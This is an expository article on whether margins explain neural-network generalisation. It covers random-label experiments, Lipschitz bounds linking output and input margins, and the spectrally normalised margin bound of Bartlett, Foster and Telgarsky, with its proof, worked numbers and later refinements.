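# Whether margins explain why neural networks generalise: Telgarsky's analyses and the test from adversarial examples

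## What a margin is and what it is meant to explain

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for every class and picking the class with the highest score. It computes the scores in layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers, the weights, and then applies a fixed function, most often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a set of labelled examples, the training set. The training error is the share of wrong answers on that set, and the test error is the share on new examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error, and a network generalises well when this gap is small.

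Large networks often classify every training example correctly and still do well on new data. One explanation is that they classify the training examples with room to spare, and that this room, called the margin, protects them from mistakes on similar new examples. Much of the present theory of margins in deep networks comes from Matus Telgarsky, whose best-known paper on the subject appeared in 2017, and his co-authors. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the network misclassify them, are a difficult test for this explanation because they suggest that the margin is sometimes very small.

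### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a perfect fit to the training data is not enough to explain good test results. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and replaced all the training labels with random ones. They then trained several standard networks on this data, with the same settings they had used for the true labels. They used stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small amount to reduce the error on a small batch of examples.

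Training did not stall on such data, even though there is nothing to learn from it. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues report for networks trained without any of the usual methods of preventing overfitting.

| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
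| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. Two of the networks fall just short of a perfect fit on random labels, but this hardly affects the argument. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% that guessing gives. The same network trained on the true labels, again without regularisation, reached 59.80% test accuracy.

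Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with pure noise, and the networks still fitted them. When they scrambled only some of the labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily with the share of scrambled labels. So a network can memorise the wrong labels while learning real patterns from the rest.

This counts against explanations that rest on capacity, the range of labellings that a class of predictors can produce. Classical theory bounds the generalisation gap by the capacity of the class. If the class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is roughly the average success of the best predictor in the class at matching random labels. For networks like these it is near its maximum, so the resulting bound on the error is vacuous, meaning 1 or more. More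 generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is about 102,000 weights, and the smallest network in the table has 1.2 million.

Regularisation, a set of techniques for limiting overfitting, doesn't explain why networks generalise either. Random cropping of the images together with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the test accuracy of the small Inception network from 85.75% to 89.05%. That gain is useful, but the network achieved most of its accuracy without these techniques.

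Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, reject the reply that training only reaches a small and well-behaved part of what the architecture can express, since training also reached the random-label networks. If the reachable part were poor in the relevant sense, training on random labels would have left training error. But the paper also notes a remark by the statistician Mikhail Belkin that the random-label results do not yet rule out bounds that depend on the data, including margin bounds. The two runs in each row of the table share an architecture, a training method and (nearly) a training error, but they produce different networks. A quantity measured on the finished network and its training data, such as the margin, can therefore differ between the two runs.

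### Two things that go by the name of margin

Write $f(x)_j$ for the score that a network $f$ gives to class $j$ on input $x$, and let $y$ be the correct class. The output margin is

$$m(x,y) = f(x)_y - \max_{j \neq y} f(x)_j ,$$

the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. If the scores for cat, dog and ship are 7, 4 and −1 and the picture shows a cat, the output margin is 3. If it shows a dog, the output margin is −3. A positive output margin means a correct answer and a negative one means a mistake.

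The input margin is a distance between inputs:

$$r(x) = \text{the smallest } \|\delta\| \text{ for which } x+\delta \text{ gets a different predicted class from } x .$$

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and the definition has to specify which norm it uses. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixels, and the maximum norm is the largest change in any one pixel. A correctly classified $x$ has an adversarial example nearby exactly when its input margin is small.

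For a given linear classifier, the output margin and the distance to the boundary differ only by a scaling factor. With two classes labelled +1 and −1 and a single score $w \cdot x$, the output margin (up to a constant factor) is $y\,(w \cdot x)$, and the distance from $x$ to the boundary is that number divided by the length of $w$. If $w = (3,4)$, which has length 5, and $x = (2,1)$, the score is 10 and the distance is 2. The lecture notes *Implicit Regularization and Margins* (Sutherland, 2025) call the smallest such distance over the training set the geometric margin. Much of the intuition about margins comes from this picture of a line with empty space on either side. In a deep network, the boundary is curved in ways too complicated to write down, and we can no longer calculate the distance from the output margin alone.

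### From an output margin to an input margin

What survives is an inequality. Let $K$ be the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, so that $\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le K\|x-x'\|$ for every pair of inputs. Start from a correctly classified $x$ with output margin $m$ and add a change $\delta$. No single score can move by more than $K\|\delta\|$. At worst the correct score falls by that amount and a rival rises by the same amount, so the gap between them closes by at most $2K\|\delta\|$. While this is less than $m$, the correct class stays on top. Hence

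$$r(x) \ge \frac{m}{2K} .$$

In the Euclidean norm this worst case cannot occur, because if one score fell by $K\|\delta\|$, that would account for the whole permitted change and the rival score could not rise. The gap closes fastest when the change is split evenly between the two scores. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) use this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* to prove the slightly better guarantee $m/(\sqrt{2}K)$. In a recent tutorial, *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give the general form, in which the divisor is $2^{1/q}K$ when inputs and scores are both measured in the $p$-norm and $1/p + 1/q = 1$. This divisor never exceeds $2K$, so $m/(2K)$ is safe in any of these norms.

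The guaranteed input margin can be tiny even when the output margin looks large. If the output margin is 10 and $K$ is 10,000, the inequality guarantees an input margin of only 0.0005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 steps, this is about an eighth of one step in a single pixel.

The network may still be robust at that point, because the inequality gives only a lower limit on the input margin. The true margin may be far larger, since $K$ is the steepest slope anywhere, including places that no data come near. Suppose the input is a single number and there are two classes, the second of which always scores 0. The first class's score equals $x$ up to $x = 20$ and rises with a slope of 10,000 after that. At $x = 10$ the output margin is 10 and $K$ is 10,000, so the guarantee is again 0.0005, even though the boundary is 10 units away, at $x = 0$.

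In practice, estimating $K$ adds a second source of slack. Feed-forward networks built from standard layers (attention layers are an exception) have a finite $K$, but training doesn't provide its value and computing it exactly is hard, so people usually substitute the product of the layers' spectral norms. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the ReLU never stretches anything, so the product is always at least $K$. It is usually much larger than $K$ because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most.

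Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each step loosened the guarantee for an ordinary network that they had trained without this kind of regularisation. Multiplying layer by layer overstated the network's Lipschitz constant by a factor of 39.9. Using the steepest slope anywhere, instead of the steepest slope near the data point, added a factor of 1.13. The remaining factor of 1.82 was the gap between the distance guaranteed by that local slope and the smallest change with which an attack called DeepFool fooled the network. Together, these factors made the smallest successful change roughly 80 times the guaranteed distance. The split between the factors is less certain than the total, because the intermediate Lipschitz constants are estimated from the steepest gradients that the search found. The total is also probably too high, because DeepFool may have missed a smaller change that works.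 Even so, most of the slack came from the crude estimate of $K$ rather than from the geometry.

Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed so that the score near the boundary equals the distance to the boundary. The guarantee is exact for these classifiers. Ordinarily trained networks lack this property, so their output margin and input margin are separate measurements.

### Why the raw number means nothing

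Multiplying all the weights and biases in the last layer of any trained network by 10 makes every score ten times as large. The order of the scores stays the same, so the network makes the same predictions on every input and its test error is unchanged, but every output margin is ten times as large. No theory that predicts test error from the raw output margin can be right, because rescaling the last layer can give that margin any positive size without changing the test error.

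The input margins are unchanged, because the boundary has not moved. $K$ has also increased by a factor of 10, so the ratio $m/K$ is the same as before. This suggests dividing the output margin by some measure of the size of the weights, which gives a normalised margin.

Several such measures exist, and they are not interchangeable. Dividing by $K$ gives the guaranteed input margin from the inequality above, up to the factor of 2. Sutherland uses another measure, which suits homogeneous networks. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. A ReLU network with $L$ layers and no added constants is homogeneous with power $L$, so doubling all the weights of a five-layer network makes its scores 32 times as large. Sutherland divides the smallest output margin on the training set by $\|w\|^L$, where $\|w\|$ is the Euclidean norm of all the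 weights together, so the quotient does not change when all the weights grow by the same factor.

A margin normalised using $\|w\|$ can change even when the network's function does not. Multiplying the first layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the function unchanged but changes $\|w\|$. The product of the spectral norms stays the same because the two factors cancel. So a statement that a network "has a large normalised margin" is incomplete without the quantity the margin was divided by.

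How margins are normalised matters for the random-label puzzle. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones, and plotted the output margins of all the training images. The two plots look alike, and they remarked that margins alone "do not seem to say much". They then divided the margins by a quantity from their bound on the test error, built from the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. After this, the margins of the random-label network lay visibly closer to zero than those of the true-label network. The random-label network had achieved similar raw margins only with much larger weights, as measured by that quantity. A margin explanation needs a difference of this kind, but one pair of training runs cannot show that the difference causes the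 gap in test error.

### Where the idea comes from

Margins are much older than deep learning. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1958, learns a linear classifier by going through the examples one at a time and correcting its weights after each mistake. A theorem from the early 1960s limits the number of corrections. If some hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes with geometric margin $\gamma$, and no example is longer than $R$, then the perceptron makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ corrections, however many dimensions the data have. Even in this early result, the margin matters only relative to the size of the inputs.

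The perceptron stops at the first separating line it finds. Vladimir Vapnik argued for choosing the line with the largest margin, and he developed this idea into the support vector machine, first with Bernhard Boser and Isabelle Guyon and then with Corinna Cortes. To find that line, one minimises $\|w\|$, the length of the weight vector, while requiring every training example to have a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The geometric margin is then $1/\|w\|$, so the smallest weight vector gives the largest margin.

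Sutherland's notes use the margin to bound the test error. Suppose some hyperplane through the origin is at least $\rho$ away from every possible input, not just the training examples. Then with high probability the largest-margin classifier from $n$ training examples has a test error of at most about $2R/(\rho\sqrt{n})$, plus a small term for bad luck in the sample, where $R$ is now the typical (root-mean-square) length of an input. With $R = 1$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $n = 40{,}000$, the main term is 10%. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, so it can be useful even when there are more dimensions than examples and the classifier could have fitted any labels. This is the linear version of what Zhang and colleagues later found in deep networks.

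Peter Bartlett, who would be a co-author of Telgarsky's twenty years later, took this step for neural networks in 1996, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*. He considered networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off smoothly at both ends, and assumed that the absolute weights going into each unit add up to at most $A$. He counted a training example as a success only if it was "distinctly correct", with an output on the right side of zero by at least some fixed amount. The error on new data is then at most the share of examples that fail this stricter test, plus a term that depends on $A$ and on the depth but not on the number of weights. This term grows steeply with depth. For $\ell$ layers it contains a constant multiple of $A$ raised to the power $\ell(\ell+1)/2$, which is the 6th power for three layers and the 55th for ten. The result also does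 not cover ReLU networks, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Still, it showed that a network could have a guarantee even with far more weights than training examples.

Striking early evidence came from boosting, a method that trains a series of simple classifiers, each focused on the examples that earlier ones misclassified, and combines their predictions by vote. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and colleagues (1998) boosted decision trees on images of letters. The training error was zero after five trees, but they kept adding trees, up to 1,000, by which time the combined classifier had more than two million nodes. The test error fell from 8.4% after five trees to 3.1% after 1,000, although on the usual view of capacity it should have risen.

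The training error stayed at zero, so it could not explain the improvement, but the margins could. Schapire and colleagues gave each tree a voting weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and defined the margin of an example as the total weight behind the correct label minus the largest weight behind any wrong one. About 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5 after five trees, and none did after a hundred. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 normalises the margins, since otherwise one could inflate them by multiplying every weight by ten.

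They also offered a reason why margins should help. If the correct label wins by a wide margin, small changes to the voting weights don't change the outcome, and a much smaller random selection of trees can replace the full vote of a thousand. On most examples, the large classifier therefore behaves like one from a far smaller collection of classifiers, for which the classical theory works. They acknowledged that their bounds were too loose for practical predictions and explained only the shape of the curves. Margin bounds have drawn the same criticism ever since.

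### Zero training error and the size of the margin

If a network classifies all $n$ training examples correctly, with no tied scores, then it has $n$ positive output margins, so the smallest is positive. By the Lipschitz inequality, the smallest input margin is positive too. This is true of every network that fits its training data, including the Inception network that fitted 50,000 random labels and then scored 9.78% on the test images. The existence of a margin therefore explains nothing about generalisation. Any explanation based on margins has to rest on the margin's size relative to the weights, and on that size being larger for the networks that generalise.

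There is some reason to expect such a difference between true and random labels. Suppose two training images lie a distance $s$ apart, have different labels, and are both classified correctly. The predicted class at the point halfway between them cannot match both labels, so at least one of the images has an input margin of at most $s/2$. By the inequality $r \ge m/(2K)$, the same image has an output margin of at most $Ks$. The network can raise this limit only by becoming steeper, which increases $K$, and dividing the margin by $K$ cancels the gain. With random labels and ten classes, an image and its nearest neighbour have different labels nine times out of ten. True labels differ less often between nearby images, so in principle they allow larger margins relative to $K$. Gradient descent may not find these larger margins, however, because zero training error does not require them.

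## How a margin limits test error: the 2017 theorem

Bartlett and colleagues divided their margins by a quantity from a theorem that puts an upper limit on a network's test error. The limit depends on the network's margins on the training set and the size of its weight matrices.

### The statement

The theorem covers networks of the form

$$F(x)=\sigma_L(A_L\,\sigma_{L-1}(A_{L-1}\cdots\sigma_1(A_1x)\cdots)),$$

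where $A_1,\dots,A_L$ are the weight matrices of the $L$ layers and there are no added constants. The functions $\sigma_i$ map zero to zero, and $\rho_i$ is the largest factor by which $\sigma_i$ can stretch a distance. For the ReLU, $\rho_i=1$.

Let the $n$ training examples be independent draws from a probability distribution, which may be any distribution at all, and choose a small failure probability $\delta$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network of this form and every threshold $\gamma>0$ satisfy

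$$\Pr[\text{error on a new example}]\;\le\;\widehat{\mathcal R}_\gamma+\widetilde{O}\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\,R_A}{\gamma\,n}\,\ln W+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The margin term $\widehat{\mathcal R}_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with an output margin of at most $\gamma$. A correctly classified example therefore counts as a failure if its margin is $\gamma$ or less, as in Bartlett's 1996 result.

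The fraction containing $R_A$ is the complexity term. $R_A$ is the spectral complexity, defined below, and $W$ is the largest number of dimensions that the input or any layer has. $\|X\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all the training inputs. If every input has length 1, $\|X\|_2$ equals $\sqrt n$, and the complexity term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as long as $R_A$ and $\gamma$ stay fixed. In practice they do not stay fixed, which causes a problem discussed later.

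The last term allows for an unlucky sample. It is small, about 0.02 in the simplest version of the proof with 50,000 examples and $\delta=1\%$. The symbol $\widetilde O$ hides a constant and some further logarithms that matter a great deal.

The inequality holds for all thresholds $\gamma$ at once, so one can choose $\gamma$ after training the network. A higher threshold lowers the complexity term but counts more training examples as failures. If most of the network's training margins are well above zero, a high threshold produces few failures, so larger margins give a better guarantee.

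### Spectral complexity

Bartlett and colleagues define the spectral complexity as a product of two factors, $R_A=P\cdot C$. The first multiplies the spectral norms $\|A_i\|_\sigma$ of all the layers,

$$P=\rho_1\|A_1\|_\sigma\cdot\rho_2\|A_2\|_\sigma\cdots\rho_L\|A_L\|_\sigma,$$

and is the usual upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. The second is the correction factor,

$$C=\left(q_1^{2/3}+\dots+q_L^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

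which combines one ratio for each layer,

$$q_i=\frac{\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}.$$

The norm $\|A^\top\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of $A$, where each row holds the incoming weights of one unit in the layer.

Dividing by the spectral norm makes the correction factor independent of the scale of the weights. With $M_i=0$, each ratio is at least 1 and at most the width of the layer. It is small when a few units hold nearly all the weight and large when many units contribute equally in different directions. The identity matrix on 1,000 units reaches the maximum ratio of 1,000, since its spectral norm is 1 and its (2,1) norm is 1,000.

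The reference matrices $M_i$ deal with such cases. Anyone applying the theorem must fix them before seeing the data, and the correction factor then depends on how far the weights are from them. For AlexNet, Bartlett and colleagues use zero. For a ResNet, in which each layer adds a change to its input, they suggest the identity. A layer that leaves its input unchanged then contributes 0 to the sum instead of $1{,}000^{2/3}=100$. The product of spectral norms still uses the full weight matrices, so a good choice of reference matrices reduces only the correction factor.

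Unlike the raw output margin, the bound accounts for rescaling of the weights. With zero reference matrices, multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies all the margins and $R_A$ by 10, so a threshold ten times as high gives exactly the same guarantee. Shifting a factor from one layer of a ReLU network to the next changes neither the margins nor $R_A$.

### From counting errors to counting networks

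The proof first replaces the error count, which can jump when a score changes slightly, with the ramp loss, which changes gradually. For an example with output margin $m$, the ramp loss is 1 if $m$ is negative, 0 if $m$ exceeds $\gamma$, and $1-m/\gamma$ in between. It is never smaller than the error count and never larger than the count of margins up to $\gamma$. So the average ramp loss on new data is at least the test error, and on the training data it is at most $\widehat{\mathcal R}_\gamma$.

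The ramp has slope $1/\gamma$, which is where the division by $\gamma$ comes from, and the output margin changes by at most twice as much as the vector of scores does. Two networks with nearly equal scores therefore have nearly equal losses, so the rest of the proof can work with approximations to a network. The factor of 2 is the same for any number of classes. Earlier proofs mostly treated each class's score separately, which introduced a factor of $\sqrt k$ for $k$ classes, about 32 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

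The next tool is the Rademacher complexity from the random-label discussion, applied now to the losses of all networks whose norms stay below given limits. Give each training example a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, and look for the network whose losses line up best with the signs:

$$\mathfrak R=\frac1n\,\mathbb E\,\sup_f\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\,\ell_\gamma(f;x_i,y_i).$$

By a standard theorem, the average loss on new data exceeds the average training loss by at most $2\mathfrak R$ plus the allowance for bad luck, for every network in the class at once. Bounding the gap therefore only requires studying how the networks behave on the $n$ training inputs.

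Without limits on the weights, $\mathfrak R$ would be near its maximum, as Zhang and colleagues observed. With limits, a network can fit random signs only if its margins can change by about $\gamma$ from one training input to the next, which requires the network to be steep. The guarantee is a uniform convergence bound, meaning that training and test error are close for every predictor in a class at once. It must hold even for the worst network in the class, including networks that training would never produce. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) gives settings in which every bound of this kind is vacuous.

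The remaining step is to bound $\mathfrak R$ for an infinite class. If a class has $N$ members and their vectors of losses have length at most $c$, Massart's lemma bounds $\mathfrak R$ by $c\sqrt{2\ln N}/n$. Bartlett and colleagues therefore approximate the infinite class with a cover, a finite set of networks such that the outputs of every network in the class on the training inputs are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the outputs of some network in the set. The resulting bound depends on the size of the cover only through its logarithm.

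### Covering one layer

Bartlett and colleagues cover each layer with a sampling argument, the Maurey sparsification lemma. The more obvious method, putting a grid on every weight, would make the bound useless for large networks, because the logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to the number of weights.

Let $X$ now be the matrix of data that enters the layer, with one example per row, and suppose that the weight matrix has a (2,1) norm of at most $b$. The layer's output is then a weighted average of outputs from matrices that each have a single non-zero weight. A layer with $d$ inputs and $m$ units has $2dm$ such matrices, one for every position and sign. If we draw $k$ of these outputs at random, with probabilities equal to the weights in the average, the expected squared distance between their plain mean and the true output is at most $b^2\|X\|_2^2/k$. At least one draw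 must therefore be within this bound.

There are at most $(2dm)^k$ possible draws, so the means of $k$ simple matrices form a cover. Choosing $k$ just large enough for a distance of $\epsilon$ gives

$$\ln N\le\left\lceil\frac{b^2\|X\|_2^2}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil\ln(2dm).$$

The number of weights now appears only inside a logarithm. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, $b=20$, and input vectors of length 1. Then $k=400/0.01=40{,}000$ draws are enough to approximate its output with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 per example, so a matrix with at most 40,000 non-zero weights can replace one with a million. If the layer had ten million weights and the same (2,1) norm, $k$ would not change, and $\ln(2dm)$ would rise only from 14.5 to 16.8.

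Schapire and colleagues used the same idea for boosting when they replaced the vote of a thousand trees with the vote of a small random selection of them. The theorem uses the (2,1) norm because it suits this argument. With the more familiar Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights), the cover would need an extra factor for the dimension.

### Putting the layers together

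In a deep network, an approximation error in one layer passes through all the later ones. If $X_i$ is the true output of layer $i$, $\widehat X_i$ its approximation and $\epsilon_i$ the new error that layer $i$ introduces, then

$$\|X_i-\widehat X_i\|_2\le\rho_i\|A_i\|_\sigma\,\|X_{i-1}-\widehat X_{i-1}\|_2+\rho_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

In a network of five ReLU layers, each with spectral norm 2, the later layers can make an error in the first layer's output 16 times as large, so the first layer needs a very fine cover. The last layer's inputs can be 16 times as long as the original data, and longer inputs make a layer harder to cover. How hard each layer is to cover therefore depends on the spectral norms of all the others, which is why the bound contains the product of all the spectral norms.

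One can divide the total error among the layers in any way. The cheapest division gives each layer a share proportional to $(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}$, where $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the limits on its (2,1) norm and its spectral norm. This is the origin of the odd exponents in the correction factor. The sizes of the layers' covers multiply, so their logarithms add, and for $\rho_i=1$ the result is

$$\ln N\le\frac{\|X\|_2^2\,\ln(2W^2)}{\epsilon^2}\left(\prod_{i}s_i^2\right)\left(\sum_i\left(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\right)^{2/3}\right)^3.$$

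Apart from the logarithm and $\epsilon^2$, the right-hand side is the square of $\|X\|_2R_A$.

Layer-by-layer induction goes back to Bartlett's 1996 paper, but the new version is much less sensitive to depth. For five layers, the old bound contained the 15th power of its limit on the weights, while the new one has a single spectral norm per layer. The induction still assumes that every layer stretches the error from below as much as it can. Telgarsky (2021), in his *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, calls the bound "loose in practice" and attributes this partly to the proof not coordinating the behaviour of the layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the same kind of looseness in the product of spectral norms.

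### Dudley's integral

A cover at a single scale $\epsilon$ would be enough to finish the proof, but the bound would be loose, because shrinking $\epsilon$ reduces the approximation error but increases the number of members in the cover. Even the best choice of $\epsilon$ gives a complexity term that falls only as $1/n^{1/4}$, so halving it would take 16 times as many examples.

Dudley's integral combines covers at many scales. It first approximates a network by a member of a very coarse cover, then adds a series of corrections, each leading to a member of a cover twice as fine. Finer covers have more members, but the corrections between them are shorter. Massart's lemma multiplies the length of the corrections by the square root of the logarithm of their number. Here $\sqrt{\ln N}$ is proportional to $1/\epsilon$, so halving the scale doubles this square root and halves the length. Every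 scale therefore contributes the same amount, and the number of scales needed grows only like $\ln n$. As a result, the complexity term falls as $1/\sqrt n$, up to a factor of $\ln n$, and halving it takes roughly four times as many examples.

The argument so far requires limits on the norms to be fixed before training. Practitioners rarely impose such limits, so Bartlett and colleagues divide all possible norms and thresholds into a grid of cases, split the failure probability $\delta$ among them, and apply the result to each case. This loosens the bound by another factor of 2 and a few logarithms, but the theorem then applies to any network that training produces, with the norms measured afterwards.

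### A worked example

Take a ReLU network with five layers, each with a spectral norm of 2 and a (2,1) norm of 20. The reference matrices are zero and the 50,000 training inputs all have length 1. The product of the spectral norms is $2^5=32$. Each ratio in the correction factor is 10, so the factor is

$$\left(5\cdot10^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}=5^{3/2}\cdot10\approx111.8,$$

and the spectral complexity is about $32\cdot111.8\approx3{,}578$. Since $\|X\|_2=\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx223.6$, the complexity term without its logarithms and constants is

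$$\frac{223.6\cdot3{,}578}{50{,}000\,\gamma}\approx\frac{16}{\gamma}.$$

At a threshold of $\gamma=10$, this is 1.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous even if every training example has a margin above 10.

Raising the threshold doesn't make the guarantee usable. The network maps zero to zero and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 32, so its vector of scores for an input of length 1 has length at most 32, and no output margin can exceed $32\sqrt2\approx45$. At a threshold of 45, the complexity term is 0.35 before constants and logarithms are included. With limits on the norms fixed in advance, the proof gives a factor of $72\ln(2W)\ln n$, which is about 5,900 for $W=1{,}000$. Including this factor raises the complexity term to about 9,500 at a threshold of 10 and about 2,100 at a threshold of 45. Reducing it to 1 at a threshold of 10, with the same norms, would take about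 37 trillion training examples.

Better weights would not help either. With zero reference matrices, $R_A$ is at least the product of the spectral norms, and no margin on an input of length 1 exceeds $\sqrt2$ times that product. With 50,000 such inputs and $W=1{,}000$, the complexity term, including its constants, is therefore above 18 for every ReLU network at every attainable threshold. A tighter proof would reduce the constants (one rounding step alone contributes a factor of about 2), but making the bound informative would take more than small refinements.

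The (2,1) norm of 20 is also a generous assumption. The inequalities in Telgarsky's notes allow a correction factor from about 11 to 11,180 for five layers of 1,000 units, and the example's 112 is near the bottom of that range.

So nobody can use the theorem to certify that a network of ordinary size has a test error below, say, 10%. It is more useful for comparing networks. If the margin explanation is right, and the bound is about equally loose for each network compared, then $\gamma n/(\|X\|_2R_A)$ should be larger for networks that generalise better. The proof does not support the second condition. Bartlett and colleagues also use the bound for comparison rather than to compute a single number.

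### How much of the bound is unavoidable

Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that part of $R_A$ is unavoidable. The bound applies to the class of ReLU networks with one output, at least two units in every other layer, and a product of spectral norms of at most $r$. For any training inputs, the Rademacher complexity of this class is at least a constant times $r\|X\|_2/n$.

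The proof writes a linear function as a deep ReLU network. For a vector $a$, the first layer computes $a\cdot x$ and $-a\cdot x$, and the ReLU sets whichever is negative to zero. The middle layers copy the two numbers, and the last layer subtracts one from the other to give $a\cdot x$. The first and last layers have spectral norms $\sqrt2\,\|a\|$ and $\sqrt2$, and the others have norm 1, so the product of the norms is $2\|a\|$. The class therefore contains every linear function with $\|a\|\le r/2$, and the complexity of linear functions is well known.

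Therefore, no analysis based on the Rademacher complexity of this class can avoid the product of the norms. The norm of the product of the matrices is often far smaller, but it can't be used instead because of the ReLU. Suppose the first layer maps a number $x$ to the pair $(x,-x)$ and the second adds the two entries. The product of the two matrices is zero, but with a ReLU between them the network computes $|x|$.

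The lower bound contains no correction factor. In the worked example it matches, up to a constant, a term of $32/223.6\approx0.14$ out of the 16, which leaves a gap of a factor of 112. The bound describes the worst members of a class, so it limits what this kind of proof can achieve, not how well a particular trained network can generalise.

Several later papers address this gap. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, note that the correction factor is always at least $L^{3/2}$ when the reference matrices are zero. Even if the inputs have length 1 and the product of the norms divided by the threshold is 1, the bound for 50,000 examples becomes vacuous at about 37 layers. They argue that some of this dependence on depth must come from the proof. If the product of the norms has the same limit, chains of one-unit layers compute the same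 set of functions whatever their length, so a satisfactory bound for them would not grow with length.

Their own bound replaces the spectral norms with Frobenius norms and needs only a factor of $\sqrt L$. They can remove even that factor if the norms are suitably limited, but the bound then decreases more slowly with $n$. Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, refines the result so that the explicit dependence on depth often disappears. But the Frobenius norm of a matrix is usually much larger than its spectral norm, and the bound multiplies the norms of all the layers, so the difference compounds with depth. For five layers of 1,000 units, the product of the Frobenius norms can be up to 32 million times the product of the spectral norms, while the correction factor of Bartlett and colleagues is at most 11,180.

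However, Golowich and colleagues strengthen the lower bound by a factor of the square root of the width, which rules out a bound that depends only on spectral norms and ignores the size of the network. Their construction is somewhat less general, since they choose the training inputs and, beyond one layer, use an activation function that does not act on each unit separately. A bound that ignores the network's size must therefore include some additional norm, such as the (2,1) norm. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that does not depend on width, using the Frobenius norm for only the first layer and spectral norms for the others.

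### The PAC-Bayes version

A few weeks after the first preprint of the theorem, *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) gave a similar bound with a shorter proof. PAC-Bayes theory gives guarantees for randomised predictors, here networks whose weights are a vector $w$ plus random noise $u$. The guarantee gets worse as the distribution of $w+u$ moves away from a "prior" distribution over weights, which is fixed before the data are seen. If both are normal distributions with variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior is centred at zero, the distance between them is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A network that tolerates more noise therefore gets a better guarantee.

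The margin determines how much noise the network tolerates. If the noise changes no score by as much as $\gamma/4$, then the gap between any two scores changes by less than $\gamma/2$, and every example with a margin above $\gamma$ keeps its label with room to spare. To find out how much noise that permits, Neyshabur and colleagues prove that adding matrices $U_i$ to the layers of a ReLU network changes its output on an input of length at most $B$ by no more than

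$$e\,B\left(\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|_\sigma\right)\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|U_i\|_\sigma}{\|A_i\|_\sigma},$$

where $e\approx2.718$, provided each $\|U_i\|_\sigma$ is at most $\|A_i\|_\sigma/L$. The product of spectral norms appears again, for the same reason as before: later layers can magnify a disturbance in an earlier one.

The outcome, leaving logarithms aside, is the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues with a different correction factor,

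$$L\left(\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{W\,\|A_i\|_F^2}{\|A_i\|_\sigma^2}\right)^{1/2},$$

where $\|A_i\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. Bartlett and colleagues claim that this never improves on their own bound and even follows from it, up to factors of $\ln W$. The derivation takes two steps. The (2,1) norm of a matrix with at most $W$ rows is at most $\sqrt W$ times its Frobenius norm, and for any list of $L$ numbers, the form with exponents 2/3 and 3/2 is at most $L$ times the root of the sum of squares. In the worked example with $W=1{,}000$, the Frobenius norms are at least 2, so the PAC-Bayes factor is at least 354 instead of 112, and the complexity term is at least $51/\gamma$ instead of $16/\gamma$.

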